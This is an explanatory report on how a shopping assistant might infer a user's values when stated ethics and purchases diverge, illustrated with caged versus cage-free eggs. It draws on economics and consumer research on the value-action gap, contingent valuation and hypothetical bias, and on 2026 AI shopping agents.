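# Inferring a User's Values When Stated Ethics and Behavior Diverge

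## What does it mean for a person's stated ethics and behavior to diverge?

People often profess ethical values that their purchases do not match. Researchers call this difference between professed values and behavior the value-action gap. It is a problem for any software that acts on a person's behalf, because the person's words and choices are both evidence of what they want, and the two can support different actions.

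Suppose a user tells a shopping assistant, during a chat about recipes, that farmers should not keep hens in cages. Over the following months, the user orders a dozen eggs every week and always picks the cheapest carton. Suppose that carton costs $3 and comes from caged hens, while a cage-free carton costs $5. If the user then asks the assistant to do the weekly shop, the assistant has to decide which eggs to buy.

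The remark about cages is a stated preference, which is what a person says they value or would choose, in a survey, a conversation or an instruction. The run of $3 cartons is evidence of a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices suggest they prefer, given the options, prices and information they had. Those conditions matter because the user may never have seen the cage-free eggs if the store's app sorts by price and lists them three screens down, or may think the hens live outdoors if the cheap carton has a picture of a meadow on it.

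The user's words and purchases can both be accurate evidence of what the user values. The user's willingness to pay, *W*, is the most they would pay, on top of $3, for the eggs to come from uncaged hens. The remark suggests that *W* is above zero, and the purchases suggest that it is below $2, provided the user saw and compared both cartons. Any value in between fits everything the user has said and done. A user whose *W* is $1.20 dislikes cages, buys caged eggs at today's prices, and would switch if the difference fell to a dollar. An assistant that classified this user simply as caring or not caring about hens would choose the wrong eggs at some prices.

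A tradeoff rate is how much of one good a person would give up for one unit of another, and willingness to pay is a tradeoff rate expressed in money. The unit can be chosen freely. A laying hen produces roughly 300 eggs a year, so a dozen eggs takes about fifteen days of one hen's life, and $1.20 a dozen is about 8 cents for each day a hen spends outside a cage. The user could also give up time, for example by accepting a later delivery from a store that stocks better eggs.

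An endorsed choice is the one a person stands by after seeing the relevant facts and the conflict between their words and actions. Here the facts would include how caged hens live and what switching costs, which is $104 a year at a carton a week. The user might say "I never looked at the label, change it," or "I do think cages are wrong, and I can't spend that this year." Both are endorsed choices, and the assistant can't tell from the purchase history which to expect.

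### Where the distinction comes from

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that answered said no. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief on the ethics of AI, traces the literature on the "attitude-behavior gap" back to that study. Unlike the egg buyer, who at first sight behaves worse than their stated ethics, the proprietors behaved better than their answers suggested.

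In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand based on choices alone, because nobody can observe utility. Its core consistency condition is that a person who buys bundle *x* when they could have afforded *y* does not buy *y* on another occasion when they could have afforded *x*. Suppose the user buys caged eggs plus $2 of coffee when cage-free eggs and no coffee would have cost the same. The purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle, and an economist can predict demand from such choices without asking the user anything or considering their remark about cages.

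In 1977, Amartya Sen objected that economists expected a single preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, what serves the person's welfare and what the person thinks ought to happen. He distinguished two ways that concern for others can affect a choice, sympathy and commitment. Someone who feels sick at the thought of caged hens and pays extra for cage-free eggs to relieve that feeling acts from sympathy, and the purchase serves the buyer's own welfare. If the thought doesn't upset the buyer, who pays extra only because they judge cages wrong, they act from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they believe is worse for themselves, so their choices are no longer a reliable guide to their welfare. Sen proposed describing people as also ranking their preference rankings, so that a person can act on one set of preferences while judging another better.

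In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams's 1982 *Utilitarianism and beyond*), John Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences to work out which ones a utilitarian should count. A person's manifest preferences are those their behavior displays, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that morality should attend to the true preferences.

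An endorsed choice resembles a true preference in Harsanyi's sense, but a researcher or an assistant can collect it, because the user actually looks at the facts and the conflict and decides. Nobody can observe what a perfectly informed and careful version of the user would want. An assistant that buys $5 eggs based on the user's "true" preference is therefore making a claim the user cannot easily check or refute. The endorsed choice is still a poorer ideal than Harsanyi's, since the user may decide with facts missing or after thirty seconds' thought. How far such reflection changes people's choices is an empirical question, and this report discusses the experiments on it later.

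### Prediction, welfare and authority

"What should go into the basket?" has different answers depending on what the assistant is for.

If the assistant's job is to predict the next purchase, the answer is the $3 carton, and the remark hardly matters. Developers like prediction because they can score it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave one AI agent a person's past choices between lotteries and another agent the same person's written instructions, then counted how many of the person's new choices each agent matched. They did not tell people that the new choices would be the benchmark, because people might then have chosen to match their own instructions. A shopping assistant in daily use can't be tested this cleanly, because once it fills the basket, it partly causes the next purchase. If it keeps adding caged eggs, every user who doesn't bother to remove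 them confirms its prediction.

Serving the user's welfare is a different task. Economists often treat the satisfaction of preferences as a stand-in for welfare. Critics reply, as Li recounts, that preferences can rest on misinformation or adapt to constrained circumstances. There is a fair welfare case for the cheap eggs if the user is short of money, and for the others if the user will feel bad on learning what the meadow picture concealed. But, as Sen's point about commitment suggests, the user may object to cages for the hens' sake, not their own. An assistant that looked only to the user's welfare would then have a reason to set the objection aside, because honoring it costs $2 and brings the user no benefit.

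The user has authority over the groceries because it is the user's money and kitchen. If the user says "never buy caged eggs," the assistant should comply because the user said so, whether or not the instruction predicts anything or makes the user better off. The user also has the right to be inconsistent, and to go on buying caged eggs while disapproving of cages. But not everything the user says is an order. "Farmers should not keep hens in cages" is an opinion about farming, and the user may have meant it as a view about the law. "Get my usual groceries" is an order, and following it means buying caged eggs. If the user has given no order about eggs, or two that conflict, respect for the user's authority doesn't settle which eggs to buy, but it suggests that the user should decide.

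The three aims usually agree, so they are easy to confuse. A routine task like reordering dish soap doesn't require distinguishing them.

### What the assistant has to go on

The evidence available to an assistant comes in several forms, and each has its price for the user.

The remark about hens took the user a few seconds and committed them to nothing, which is a reason to discount it. But a person can also express a view about something no store near them sells, which their purchases can't show.

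Instructions take more effort because the user has to foresee cases. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which the traveler would have ruled out had it come to mind. Similarly, "Only cage-free" doesn't cover a week when the store has run out or the premium is $6. Writing instructions also takes time, so Ellis and Huang kept everyone in their experiment on the instruction-writing screen for at least a minute to reduce the incentive to rush. An instruction also costs the user money if the assistant follows it, in this case $2 a week.

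The user was going to buy eggs anyway, so using the purchases as evidence adds no expense, but each one reveals little about the user's preferences. Ellis and Huang note that an instruction can in principle be as precise as its writer likes, whereas a limited number of choices typically cannot determine a preference exactly. Twenty egg purchases at the same two prices rule out an accidental selection, but otherwise support only the same conclusion as the first, that *W* is probably below $2. One purchase in a week when cage-free eggs were on sale at $3.75 would be more informative than the other twenty.

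A correction is a change the user makes to something the assistant proposed, such as swapping one carton of eggs for another before paying. It takes only a few taps, but the user has to notice the item first. A correction is therefore strong evidence of what the user prefers, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of approval. A user who leaves the $3 eggs in the basket may have approved them or may not have read that far.

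Regret costs the user more than the other signals because it comes after they have paid for the eggs and often eaten them. It is also the closest of these signals to an endorsed choice, since it tends to follow new information. Few people volunteer their regrets to a grocery app. Companies can make regret cheaper to act on, for example with free returns, but these are of little use for eggs. A user can also regret something they said rather than something they bought, and want the assistant to stop bringing up a comment they made about hens last spring.

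### Agents that already buy

When people with opinions about the treatment of hens chose their own eggs, the gap between their stated ethics and their purchases was mainly a question for economists and psychologists. During 2026, several large companies released assistants that shop for their users, so the question now matters for the design of assistants too.

Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) described an early AI shopping assistant in February. It turns a list or a photo into a basket using prices, availability and the user's past orders. Meta followed in September with Muse, a general personal agent that can browse, fill in forms and check out. OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the same month. On December 2, it extended them from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to Europe (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots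 can make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Since the same day, they have also been able to prepare a basket at the French supermarket chain Carrefour and choose a delivery slot (Pujol, *ChatGPT peut maintenant remplir votre panier Carrefour à votre place*, 2026).

Public opinion on these products also seems to show a small value-action gap. Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Yet Muse reached the top of the App Store that month, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. People can install an agent without letting it spend their money, so these two facts may be compatible, just as the user's remark and the user's eggs may be.

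The products rely on different evidence. In *Meet Clementine* (2026), Instacart's chief executive says the company's grocery assistant, Clementine, learns from "the preferences you share and the way you've shopped." Customers can save a setting such as "organic" once and have it apply everywhere, or type "shop my usuals" to get a list built from past orders. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that will act on details a person mentioned only once and "forget" specific things on request. Based on those descriptions, "shop my usuals" would bring the egg buyer the $3 carton, while an agent that acted on a passing remark might well choose the $5 one. Neither announcement gives a rule for a user whose remarks and orders conflict.

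The examples also favor saving money. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* begins its list of everyday uses with catching a rise in an internet bill and claiming back $300 on a television that has gone on sale. Clementine offers to find lower-cost alternatives. Most users will welcome that, but for the egg buyer, saving money is one side of the conflict, so an assistant that saves money by default favors that side.

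For now, both large agents need the user's approval before paying. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and that OpenAI expects to give its agents more control over time. The wallet was first open only to US subscribers on the more expensive plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that US subscribers on the $20 plan can now use it too. Muse also requires separate approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a card.

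Approval at checkout helps users catch large mistakes more than small ones. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that the total still looks plausible when the price is right but the shoe size is wrong. A carton of caged eggs on line fourteen of a grocery order is even harder to spot. Asking for approval more often may not help. Meta's executives said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. An assistant that treats each approval as new evidence that the user prefers caged eggs would be learning mostly from approvals given by reflex.

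The companies have their own interests in what users buy. Instacart reports that orders placed through Clementine contain more items than its typical order and exceed its average basket of $115, but these figures measure sales rather than any of the three aims above. PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026) reported on December 4 that the company was testing ads in the assistant for the first time. If an egg producer can pay for a place among the suggestions, a user's later purchase of its eggs is weaker evidence of what the user prefers.

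## How closely do ethical purchases follow stated values?

In one survey, 65% of people said they wanted to buy more sustainable products, and 26% said they did. Solano-Hermosilla and Barreiro-Hurle (2025), in *Are consumers' attitudes regarding sustainability reflected on food choices?*, cite these figures as a sign of the value-action gap, but both are self-reported. Their own study didn't measure actual purchases either. They had 20,133 shoppers in ten European countries choose between pictures of food packages at different prices, and also asked what mattered most to them when buying food. The motives people named were reflected in their choices, though differently for health and for the environment.

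Most research on green consumption has this design, and a person who wants to seem consistent can adjust both answers. Schäufele and Janssen (2021), in *How and Why Does the Attitude-Behavior Gap Differ Between Product Categories*, describe a 2016 study by Moser that suggests how much this matters. Moser had survey answers and retail panel records for German shoppers in five categories: chocolate, eggs, meat, milk and yogurt. Environmental attitudes predicted the green purchases that people reported, but had no detectable effect on recorded purchases in any category. An assistant that wants to predict which eggs a user will buy from a remark about hens should therefore give much more weight to the few studies that observed purchases.

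### German households and their receipts

Several of these studies use household panels run by GfK, a market research company. Throughout 2016, 8,400 German households scanned the barcodes of the food they bought and entered prices and quantities. They also filled in a long questionnaire about food and values. Schäufele and Janssen used the 8,065 households with complete answers and calculated the share of each household's food spending that year that went on organic products.

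They measured attitudes with three statements, such as "When buying food, I prefer organic food," which people rated from 1 to 5. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. In the model, seven food values, including concern for animal welfare, health and price, affect a household's attitude to organic food, which in turn affects its purchases. The values can also affect purchases directly, and the model adjusts for income, education and age.

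The effect of attitude on organic purchases was 0.46. This means that if two households were otherwise alike but one was a standard deviation more favorable to organic food, that household's organic share would be about half a standard deviation higher. The effect was much smaller for single categories of food.

| Organic purchases of | Households that bought none | Effect of attitude | Variation the whole model explains |
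|---|---|---|---|
| All food | 3.5% | 0.46 | 28.8% |
| Cheese | 73.1% | 0.29 | 14.0% |
| Sweets | 75.7% | 0.25 | 10.8% |
| Frozen food | 73.4% | 0.24 | 8.7% |
| Meat | 81.8% | 0.21 | 9.6% |

The same values and demographics explained 52.6% of the variation in attitudes, so people's questionnaire answers predicted their other answers far better than they predicted their shopping. Animal welfare had the strongest effect of any value on attitudes (0.40), but its total effect on organic purchases was only 0.17, about the same as health's. A liking for convenience had no effect on attitudes but a negative effect on purchases. A user who likes easy meals may therefore speak as warmly of organic food as anyone else but buy less of it.

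Schäufele and Janssen also compare the share of households that agreed with each of the three statements (23% to 28%) with the share that spent at least a fifth of their food budget on organic products (4%). But people who say they prefer organic food haven't committed to spending a fifth of their food budget on it. If the cutoff were 5%, 18.7% of households would meet it, and most of the gap would disappear. The correlation between attitudes and purchases is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

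*Consumer segmentation based on three dimensions of sustainable food consumption* sorts the same 8,400 households by the share of their food budget spent on organic products, fresh meat and sweet snacks. A quarter were heavy meat buyers, who spent 11% of their budget on fresh meat, about twice the average. Yet 27% of these buyers (the paper elsewhere gives 28% and "approximately a third") said they were consciously eating less meat. A smaller group, 8% of households, spent about 18% of its budget on organic food. Two-thirds of this group said they were cutting down on meat, but they bought about as much of it as mainstream households, with less pork and more beef and poultry.

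The data can't show that these people are hypocrites. "I am cutting down" is a claim about change, and the purchases cover a single year. A household that had reduced meat from 15% of its budget to 11% would be telling the truth and would still be a heavy meat buyer. The data also leave out processed meat, which some households may have given up first, and they combine the purchases of everyone in the home with one person's answers. A shopping assistant with several years of a user's orders could check such a claim better than the researchers could.

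The segmentation is evidence against generalizing from one ethical purchase to another. The share of spending on organic food had a correlation of only −0.11 with the share spent on meat, so knowing that a user buys organic milk barely helps predict how much beef they want.

A newer panel study, Frankfurt School's *Mind the Gap! How can the sustainability attitude–behavior gap be closed?* (2024), covers 12,863 German households. Those with positive attitudes to sustainability met 14.6% of their demand for everyday consumer goods with sustainable products. Richer and poorer households had similar attitudes, but the richer ones bought more sustainably, and the gap was widest for meat and dairy, where the price differences were especially large. This suggests that households with the same stated value can buy quite differently depending on what they can afford. The school ran the study with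 the company that runs the panel and sells its data to manufacturers, which may explain the emphasis on better products and marketing but less readily explains the income finding.

### Watching shoppers choose

Receipts don't show what a shopper saw on the shelf. Lehmann and Sheffi avoided this problem in *Consumers’ (not so) Green Purchase Behavior* (2020) by observing shoppers in the aisles of three supermarkets around Boston. The stores put green frames around the shelves that held sustainable versions of detergents, cleaners and paper products, beside the regular ones. The researchers noted which version a shopper put in the cart and interviewed the shopper at the end of the aisle. They chose household goods because people often buy organic food for their health, which would have confused the results.

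Of the 220 shoppers in the analysis, 14% chose a sustainable product, although they gave an average answer of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether they intended to buy environmentally friendly products.

Shoppers with stronger intentions to buy sustainably were still more likely to do so. Lehmann and Sheffi estimated the probability of a sustainable choice as Φ(−1.076 + 0.61*z*), where *z* is how many standard deviations a shopper's intention lies above the average and Φ converts the result into a probability. That gives 14% for a shopper with average intentions, 32% at one standard deviation above average and 56% at two. They conclude that even shoppers with the strongest intentions had about a 50% chance of choosing the sustainable product.

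There may have been no shoppers that keen. The average answer was 5.5 and the maximum was 7, so an answer could be two standard deviations above average only if the standard deviation were 0.75 points or less, which would be unusually small for this kind of scale. The probabilities are also approximate. Averaged over a normal distribution of intentions, they imply that 18% of shoppers would choose green, not 14%. Shoppers were interviewed after they chose, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what was in their cart, which would make intentions look more predictive than they are.

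The study also suggests that some kinds of statement predict people's intentions better than others. Attitudes had an effect of only 0.13 on intentions, while what the researchers call "subjective norms" had an effect of 0.82. They infer that social pressure matters and that attitudes hardly do. But their attitude questions were about the world, such as whether climate change needs quick action, and nearly everyone agreed. The questions on norms included "I prefer buying 'green' household products" and one about feeling a personal obligation to buy sustainable products, which most people would call attitudes. A more cautious reading is that people's statements about their own shopping predict what they intend to buy better than their opinions about the world, such as the egg buyer's remark about cages, which predict little.

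### A label on the coffee bins

Surveys and observed purchases can both mislead about causes. Shoppers who buy green products may differ from others in income, habits or the stores they use. In an experiment, researchers can change only the ethical information or the price. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment of this kind, run in 26 stores of a US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009.

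Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and sets rules on labor and farming. The stores sold two certified coffees from self-service bins, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. For the first experiment, the researchers removed the other references to Fair Trade from the bins. They then put a Fair Trade label on both coffees in half the stores. In the other half, they used a placebo label of the same size and color with only the supplier's brand name, because any new label can attract attention. After four weeks, the two groups swapped labels for another four, so the researchers could compare each store with itself.

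The Fair Trade label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%. The estimates were 13% for the blend and 8% for the French Roast, though the French Roast estimate is less certain. Certified and ordinary coffee cost the same, so shoppers who responded to the label did not pay more to act on their ethics.

In the second experiment, both coffees always carried a Fair Trade label. The researchers raised their prices by $1 in half the stores, then swapped the groups as before. Where the price went up, the label read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" so that shoppers would connect the extra dollar with the farmers. Sales of the blend fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99, since sales of that coffee rose by about 16%, although this estimate is imprecise. Sales of the French Roast rose by 2% when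 its price rose by 8%.

The 90% confidence interval for the French Roast runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%, so its sales may not have risen at all. Even so, it did much better than the store's earlier sales records would predict. When the chain changed the price of a coffee without mentioning Fair Trade, a 1% change in price typically moved sales by about 4% in the opposite direction. At that rate, the French Roast should have lost a third of its sales. The blend lost nearly as much as its past sales would predict, so the message about farmers did little to protect its sales. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier price changes were temporary discounts, and shoppers may respond differently to a price rise.

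These results describe average demand in a particular kind of store. The chain was relatively expensive and known for supporting social causes. In a survey of about 450 of its shoppers, 90% knew what the Fair Trade label meant, whereas only 23% of US consumers in a 2007 study recognized the logo. On the other hand, the experiment took place during a deep recession, when people were probably more careful about prices than usual.

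The experiment shows much less about any one person, because the chain kept no records of individual customers. Suppose a store sells 100 pounds of a coffee with the placebo label and 110 pounds with the Fair Trade label. The extra ten pounds could come from ten new customers, from a hundred existing customers who each bought a tenth more, or from gaining thirty customers who liked the label and losing twenty who disliked it. Total sales are the same in each case, but an assistant would have to treat these customers differently.

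The researchers also didn't measure the values of the people who bought the coffee, so they can't say whether the shoppers who responded to the label were the ones who say they care about farmers. A shopper who paid $12.99 for the French Roast may have been willing to pay an extra dollar for Fair Trade or may just have wanted French Roast. An assistant could use an experiment like this to estimate roughly how *W*, the egg buyer's willingness to pay, varies among shoppers, but not to determine where this user falls.

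### What a correlation predicts about one user

What a user says is a natural guide to where they fall within that range. *Study on consumers' motivation to buy green food based on meta-analysis* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combined 132 results from 45 papers to estimate how closely eight motives correlate with green purchasing. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Attitude had the highest correlation, at 0.62, and general environmental awareness had a much lower one, at 0.35.

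Cheng and colleagues calculated the 0.62 by pooling studies of purchase intentions with studies of purchase decisions, so it is not a correlation between attitudes and observed purchases. They report that motives had weaker links with actual purchases than with intentions, and that results varied greatly from study to study. They also found that people who were more aware of prices reported more green purchasing (0.28), whereas Schäufele and Janssen found that price-conscious households bought less organic food. Cheng and colleagues urge caution about their price result, and the studies may have meant different things by price awareness. The analysis has no correlation between intention and purchase because intention is not one of its eight motives. The nearest figure from observed choices is Lehmann and Sheffi's 0.61, which comes from 220 people.

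If 0.62 applied to purchases, which is a generous assumption, attitudes would account for 38% of the variation in purchases between people (0.62 squared). Predictions of a user's purchases based on their attitude would have a typical error 78% as large as predictions made without any information about the user. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a user with an above-average attitude would have a 71% chance of being an above-average buyer, compared with 50% for a guess. The chance falls to 65% with the 0.46 from the German receipts, treated as a simple correlation.

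For predicting a single purchase, the share of people who buy the ethical product often matters more than the user's stated values. An assistant that predicted "no organic meat" for every German household in 2016 would have been right 82% of the time. In the Boston stores, predicting the regular product for everybody would have been right 86% of the time. By Lehmann and Sheffi's formula, shoppers are more likely to choose the green product than the regular one only if their intentions are at least 1.76 standard deviations above average, which is true of about 4% of them. For everyone else, knowing their intentions would not change the prediction.

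It would change the assistant's confidence, though. The assistant has much more reason to ask a user about the green detergent if there is a 32% chance they want it than if there is a 5% chance.

A correlation also doesn't measure amounts. If every household in Germany halved its organic spending, the correlation between attitudes and purchases would stay the same. An assistant can use the correlation to infer that a user who objects strongly to cages probably has a higher *W* than one who doesn't mind them, but not whether that *W* is 40 cents or $4. The assistant needs to know this when the difference in price is $2.

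### Vague questions and specific purchases

Some psychologists think researchers have created much of the gap by asking the wrong questions. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts a behavior well only when the two are compatible, meaning they concern the same action, target, context and time. The egg buyer's remark matches a purchase on none of these, because it is about what farmers do rather than what shoppers buy, and it mentions no carton, store or week. It would more closely match a vote on banning cages.

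The German data allow a rough test of the compatibility principle. Schäufele and Janssen asked about organic food in general, and the answers predicted total organic purchases (0.46) much better than organic purchases of meat or cheese (0.21 and 0.29), as the principle implies. The researchers say that questions about each product might have narrowed the gaps. But almost anything should predict a year's total better than it predicts one category, because the total averages out accidents such as a week when the store had no organic cheese. Education doesn't depend on how the questions about values were worded, yet its effect also shrank, from 0.09 for all food to between 0.05 and 0.07 for the four categories. The effect of attitudes fell more steeply than that in most categories, so compatibility probably explains some of the drop but not all.

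A more radical view goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1963 that the supposed inconsistency comes from ignoring how hard different acts are. Florian Kaiser and others have developed this into what they call the Campbell paradigm. Suppose a person has a level of commitment *c* to animal welfare and each act has a difficulty *d*. The probability *p* that the person performs the act is then given by

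ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* − *d*.

If the egg buyer's commitment is 0, the difficulty of criticizing cages is −2 and the difficulty of buying the $5 carton is 2, then the user has an 88% chance of criticizing cages and a 12% chance of buying the eggs. Both probabilities follow from the same commitment, so they are not inconsistent. A user who bought the $5 carton but wouldn't criticize cages would be puzzling. LaPiere's hotel owners fit the same pattern, since refusing guests by letter is easier than turning them away at the desk.

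Yamoah and Acquaye (2019), in *Unravelling the Attitude-Behaviour Gap Paradox for Sustainable Food Consumption*, say they validated this theory. They used till receipts and loyalty-card data from 1.8 million British customers to study sales of sustainably grown apples, and found that past purchases, price, availability and variety all affected sales. This is good evidence that difficulty matters, but sales records don't include attitudes, so they can't show that difficulty explains the whole gap between what people say and what they buy.

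Other evidence is mixed. The Boston shoppers behaved roughly as the paradigm predicts: few chose the green product, but the share who did rose with intention. Moser's result is harder to reconcile with the paradigm. People with the strongest attitudes should perform even a difficult act more often than others, but Moser did not detect this pattern. A defender could reply that Moser asked about the environment in general, which is the compatibility objection again.

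Treating each act as equally difficult for everyone is also a problem. The Frankfurt School study found that richer and poorer households had similar attitudes but made different purchases, which suggests that the same price premium is a bigger obstacle for some people than for others. An assistant that ignored this would mistake a tight budget for a lack of concern for hens.

So comparing the percentage of people who hold a value with the percentage who buy the matching product does exaggerate the gap. Questions that included the price would remove part of it. For the egg buyer, that means asking something like "Would you pay $5 instead of $3 for cage-free eggs in this week's order?" Even then, the buyer can say yes without paying the extra $2.

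## How much do valuation surveys overstate what people pay?

In economics, hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In the typical comparison, the stated amount is about 1.4 times the amount paid. Published averages of this ratio range from 1.2 to 3.2, and the reasons for that range matter to anyone correcting one person's answer. Much of the research grew out of a dispute over how to price things that nobody can buy.

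### How a contingent valuation survey works

Someone in Ohio may want Alaska's coast to stay clean even if they never plan to visit. Economists can't infer this from what the person buys, because a clean coast is a public good, a benefit that many people share whether or not they paid for it. The egg buyer has a similar problem, since they can pay extra for a cage-free carton but can't buy a ban on cages.

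Contingent valuation is a survey method for goods like these. Researchers ask people what they would pay for the good, or how they would vote on it at a given cost. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes what a good survey involves. If a state wanted to know what a ban on hen cages was worth to its residents, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Researchers describe how caged hens live and the ban that the state is considering, in terms that people without a high school degree can understand.
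2. They explain how everyone would have to pay if the ban went ahead, usually through a tax or a utility bill.
3. They ask each person to vote for or against the ban at a single cost, such as $50 a year. Different people get different costs at random.
4. They ask follow-up questions to check whether people understood and believed the description.
5. They use the share of yes votes at each cost to estimate willingness to pay.

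Suppose 60% of people vote yes at $25, 40% at $50 and 20% at $100. Then 20% would pay at least $100, another 20% between $50 and $100, and another 20% between $25 and $50. A cautious researcher counts everyone at the bottom of their range, which gives an average of 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 + 0.2 × $25 = $35. The true average could be much higher, because nobody asked the 20% who voted yes at $100 whether they would pay $500.

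### The dispute over the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, spilling over 250,000 barrels of crude oil and fouling 1,300 miles of shoreline, according to *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012). The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey, which *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) later described. The questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs. From the answers, the researchers estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. Other economists valued the recreation lost in the area at $4 million, so nearly the whole sum depended on survey answers.

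Exxon settled for about $3 billion, roughly two-thirds of which went to response and restoration. Research it had sponsored for the case concluded overall that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US government then asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to examine the method for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that surveys tend to overstate what people would pay. One experiment they reviewed concerned two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. Researchers asked some people whether they would donate money to maintain the rivers' flow, and gave others the chance to donate. More people said they would donate than actually did, but the amounts were not much different.

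The panel still concluded that careful surveys could provide "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment." It favored interviewing people in person, and asking them to vote yes or no rather than asking for the most they would pay. It also advised researchers to remind people of other uses for their money and, when in doubt about the design, to choose the option likely to give the lower estimate.

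Jerry Hausman, who had edited the volume of Exxon-sponsored research, was not persuaded. In a 1994 article with the same main title as Carson's, *Contingent Valuation*, he and Diamond argued that survey answers should at least be consistent with one another, since there is no market to check them against. They proposed an adding-up test with three groups. The first group says what it would pay to save Prince William Sound, where the tanker ran aground. The second is told that this sound is already safe and says what it would pay to save another sound. The third says what it would pay to save both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, but Hausman later predicted that all three would be about the same. If each group offered $30, the first two amounts would total $60, twice what the third group offered for both sounds.

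Eighteen years later, Hausman (2012) again called the method hopeless in *Contingent Valuation*. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, name similar sums for very different amounts of a good, and demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He believed respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly" and that their answers should have no weight in public decisions.

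Carson replied that several of these oddities also appear when people spend real money. The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up is about as large in market tests as in surveys, and students have failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza. Carson also argued that leaving a good's value out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to setting it at zero, which is unlikely to be right if the public cares about the good. Both men had been involved in the case, Carson as leader of the economic side of the government's damage assessment for the spill.

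Kling and colleagues tried to give readers criteria for judging the method themselves. By Carson's account, they found that survey results had matched real votes well, and that a more realistic economic theory also predicts a difference between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. *From Hopeless to Curious* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) also replied to Hausman, but did not try to prove that the debate was settled in the method's favor.

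Carson's comparison with real markets is a good defense against the charge that surveys are uniquely incoherent, but it also raises a problem for inferring what a person values. If people's valuations of coffee and pizza don't add up, even their purchases may not reveal a single tradeoff rate. Their answers to an assistant's questions may not reveal one either. An assistant that asked the egg buyer "How much extra would you pay to avoid caged eggs?" would probably get a smaller number than one that asked "How much would you have to save to go back to them?"

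Hausman would rather Congress decide without a survey estimate. A shopping assistant can't avoid estimates so easily, because it has to choose which eggs to buy. If it ignores the remark about hens, it treats *W*, the buyer's willingness to pay for uncaged hens, as zero. But it can ask the user to decide, much as Hausman would leave the decision to Congress.

### Why the averages disagree

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) collected 83 comparisons between stated and real payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60.

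A few large ratios can produce this difference. Suppose seven studies find ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5, 2.0 and 10.25. The median is 1.35, while the mean is 2.60. Without the last study, the mean would be 1.33. Ratios easily produce outliers because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. If people say they would pay $5 and then pay 50 cents, the ratio is 10, although they were wrong by only $4.50.

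Later reviews show the same pattern. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) used 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found nearly the same median as Murphy and colleagues but a lower mean. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and reported a mean ratio of 3.2. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only consumer goods and found an average bias of 21%.

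| Review | Comparisons | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 | – |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 | – | 3.2 | 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | – | – | 1.21 |

The pooled ratio of 1.79 comes from the same review as the mean of 3.2. Kanya and colleagues calculated it from the comparisons with enough statistical detail, averaging the logarithms of their ratios and giving more weight to the precise ones. On a log scale, stating twice what one pays and stating half are errors of equal size, so the largest ratios have less influence than in an ordinary mean. In the example of seven studies, averaging the logs gives 1.72, even with equal weights.

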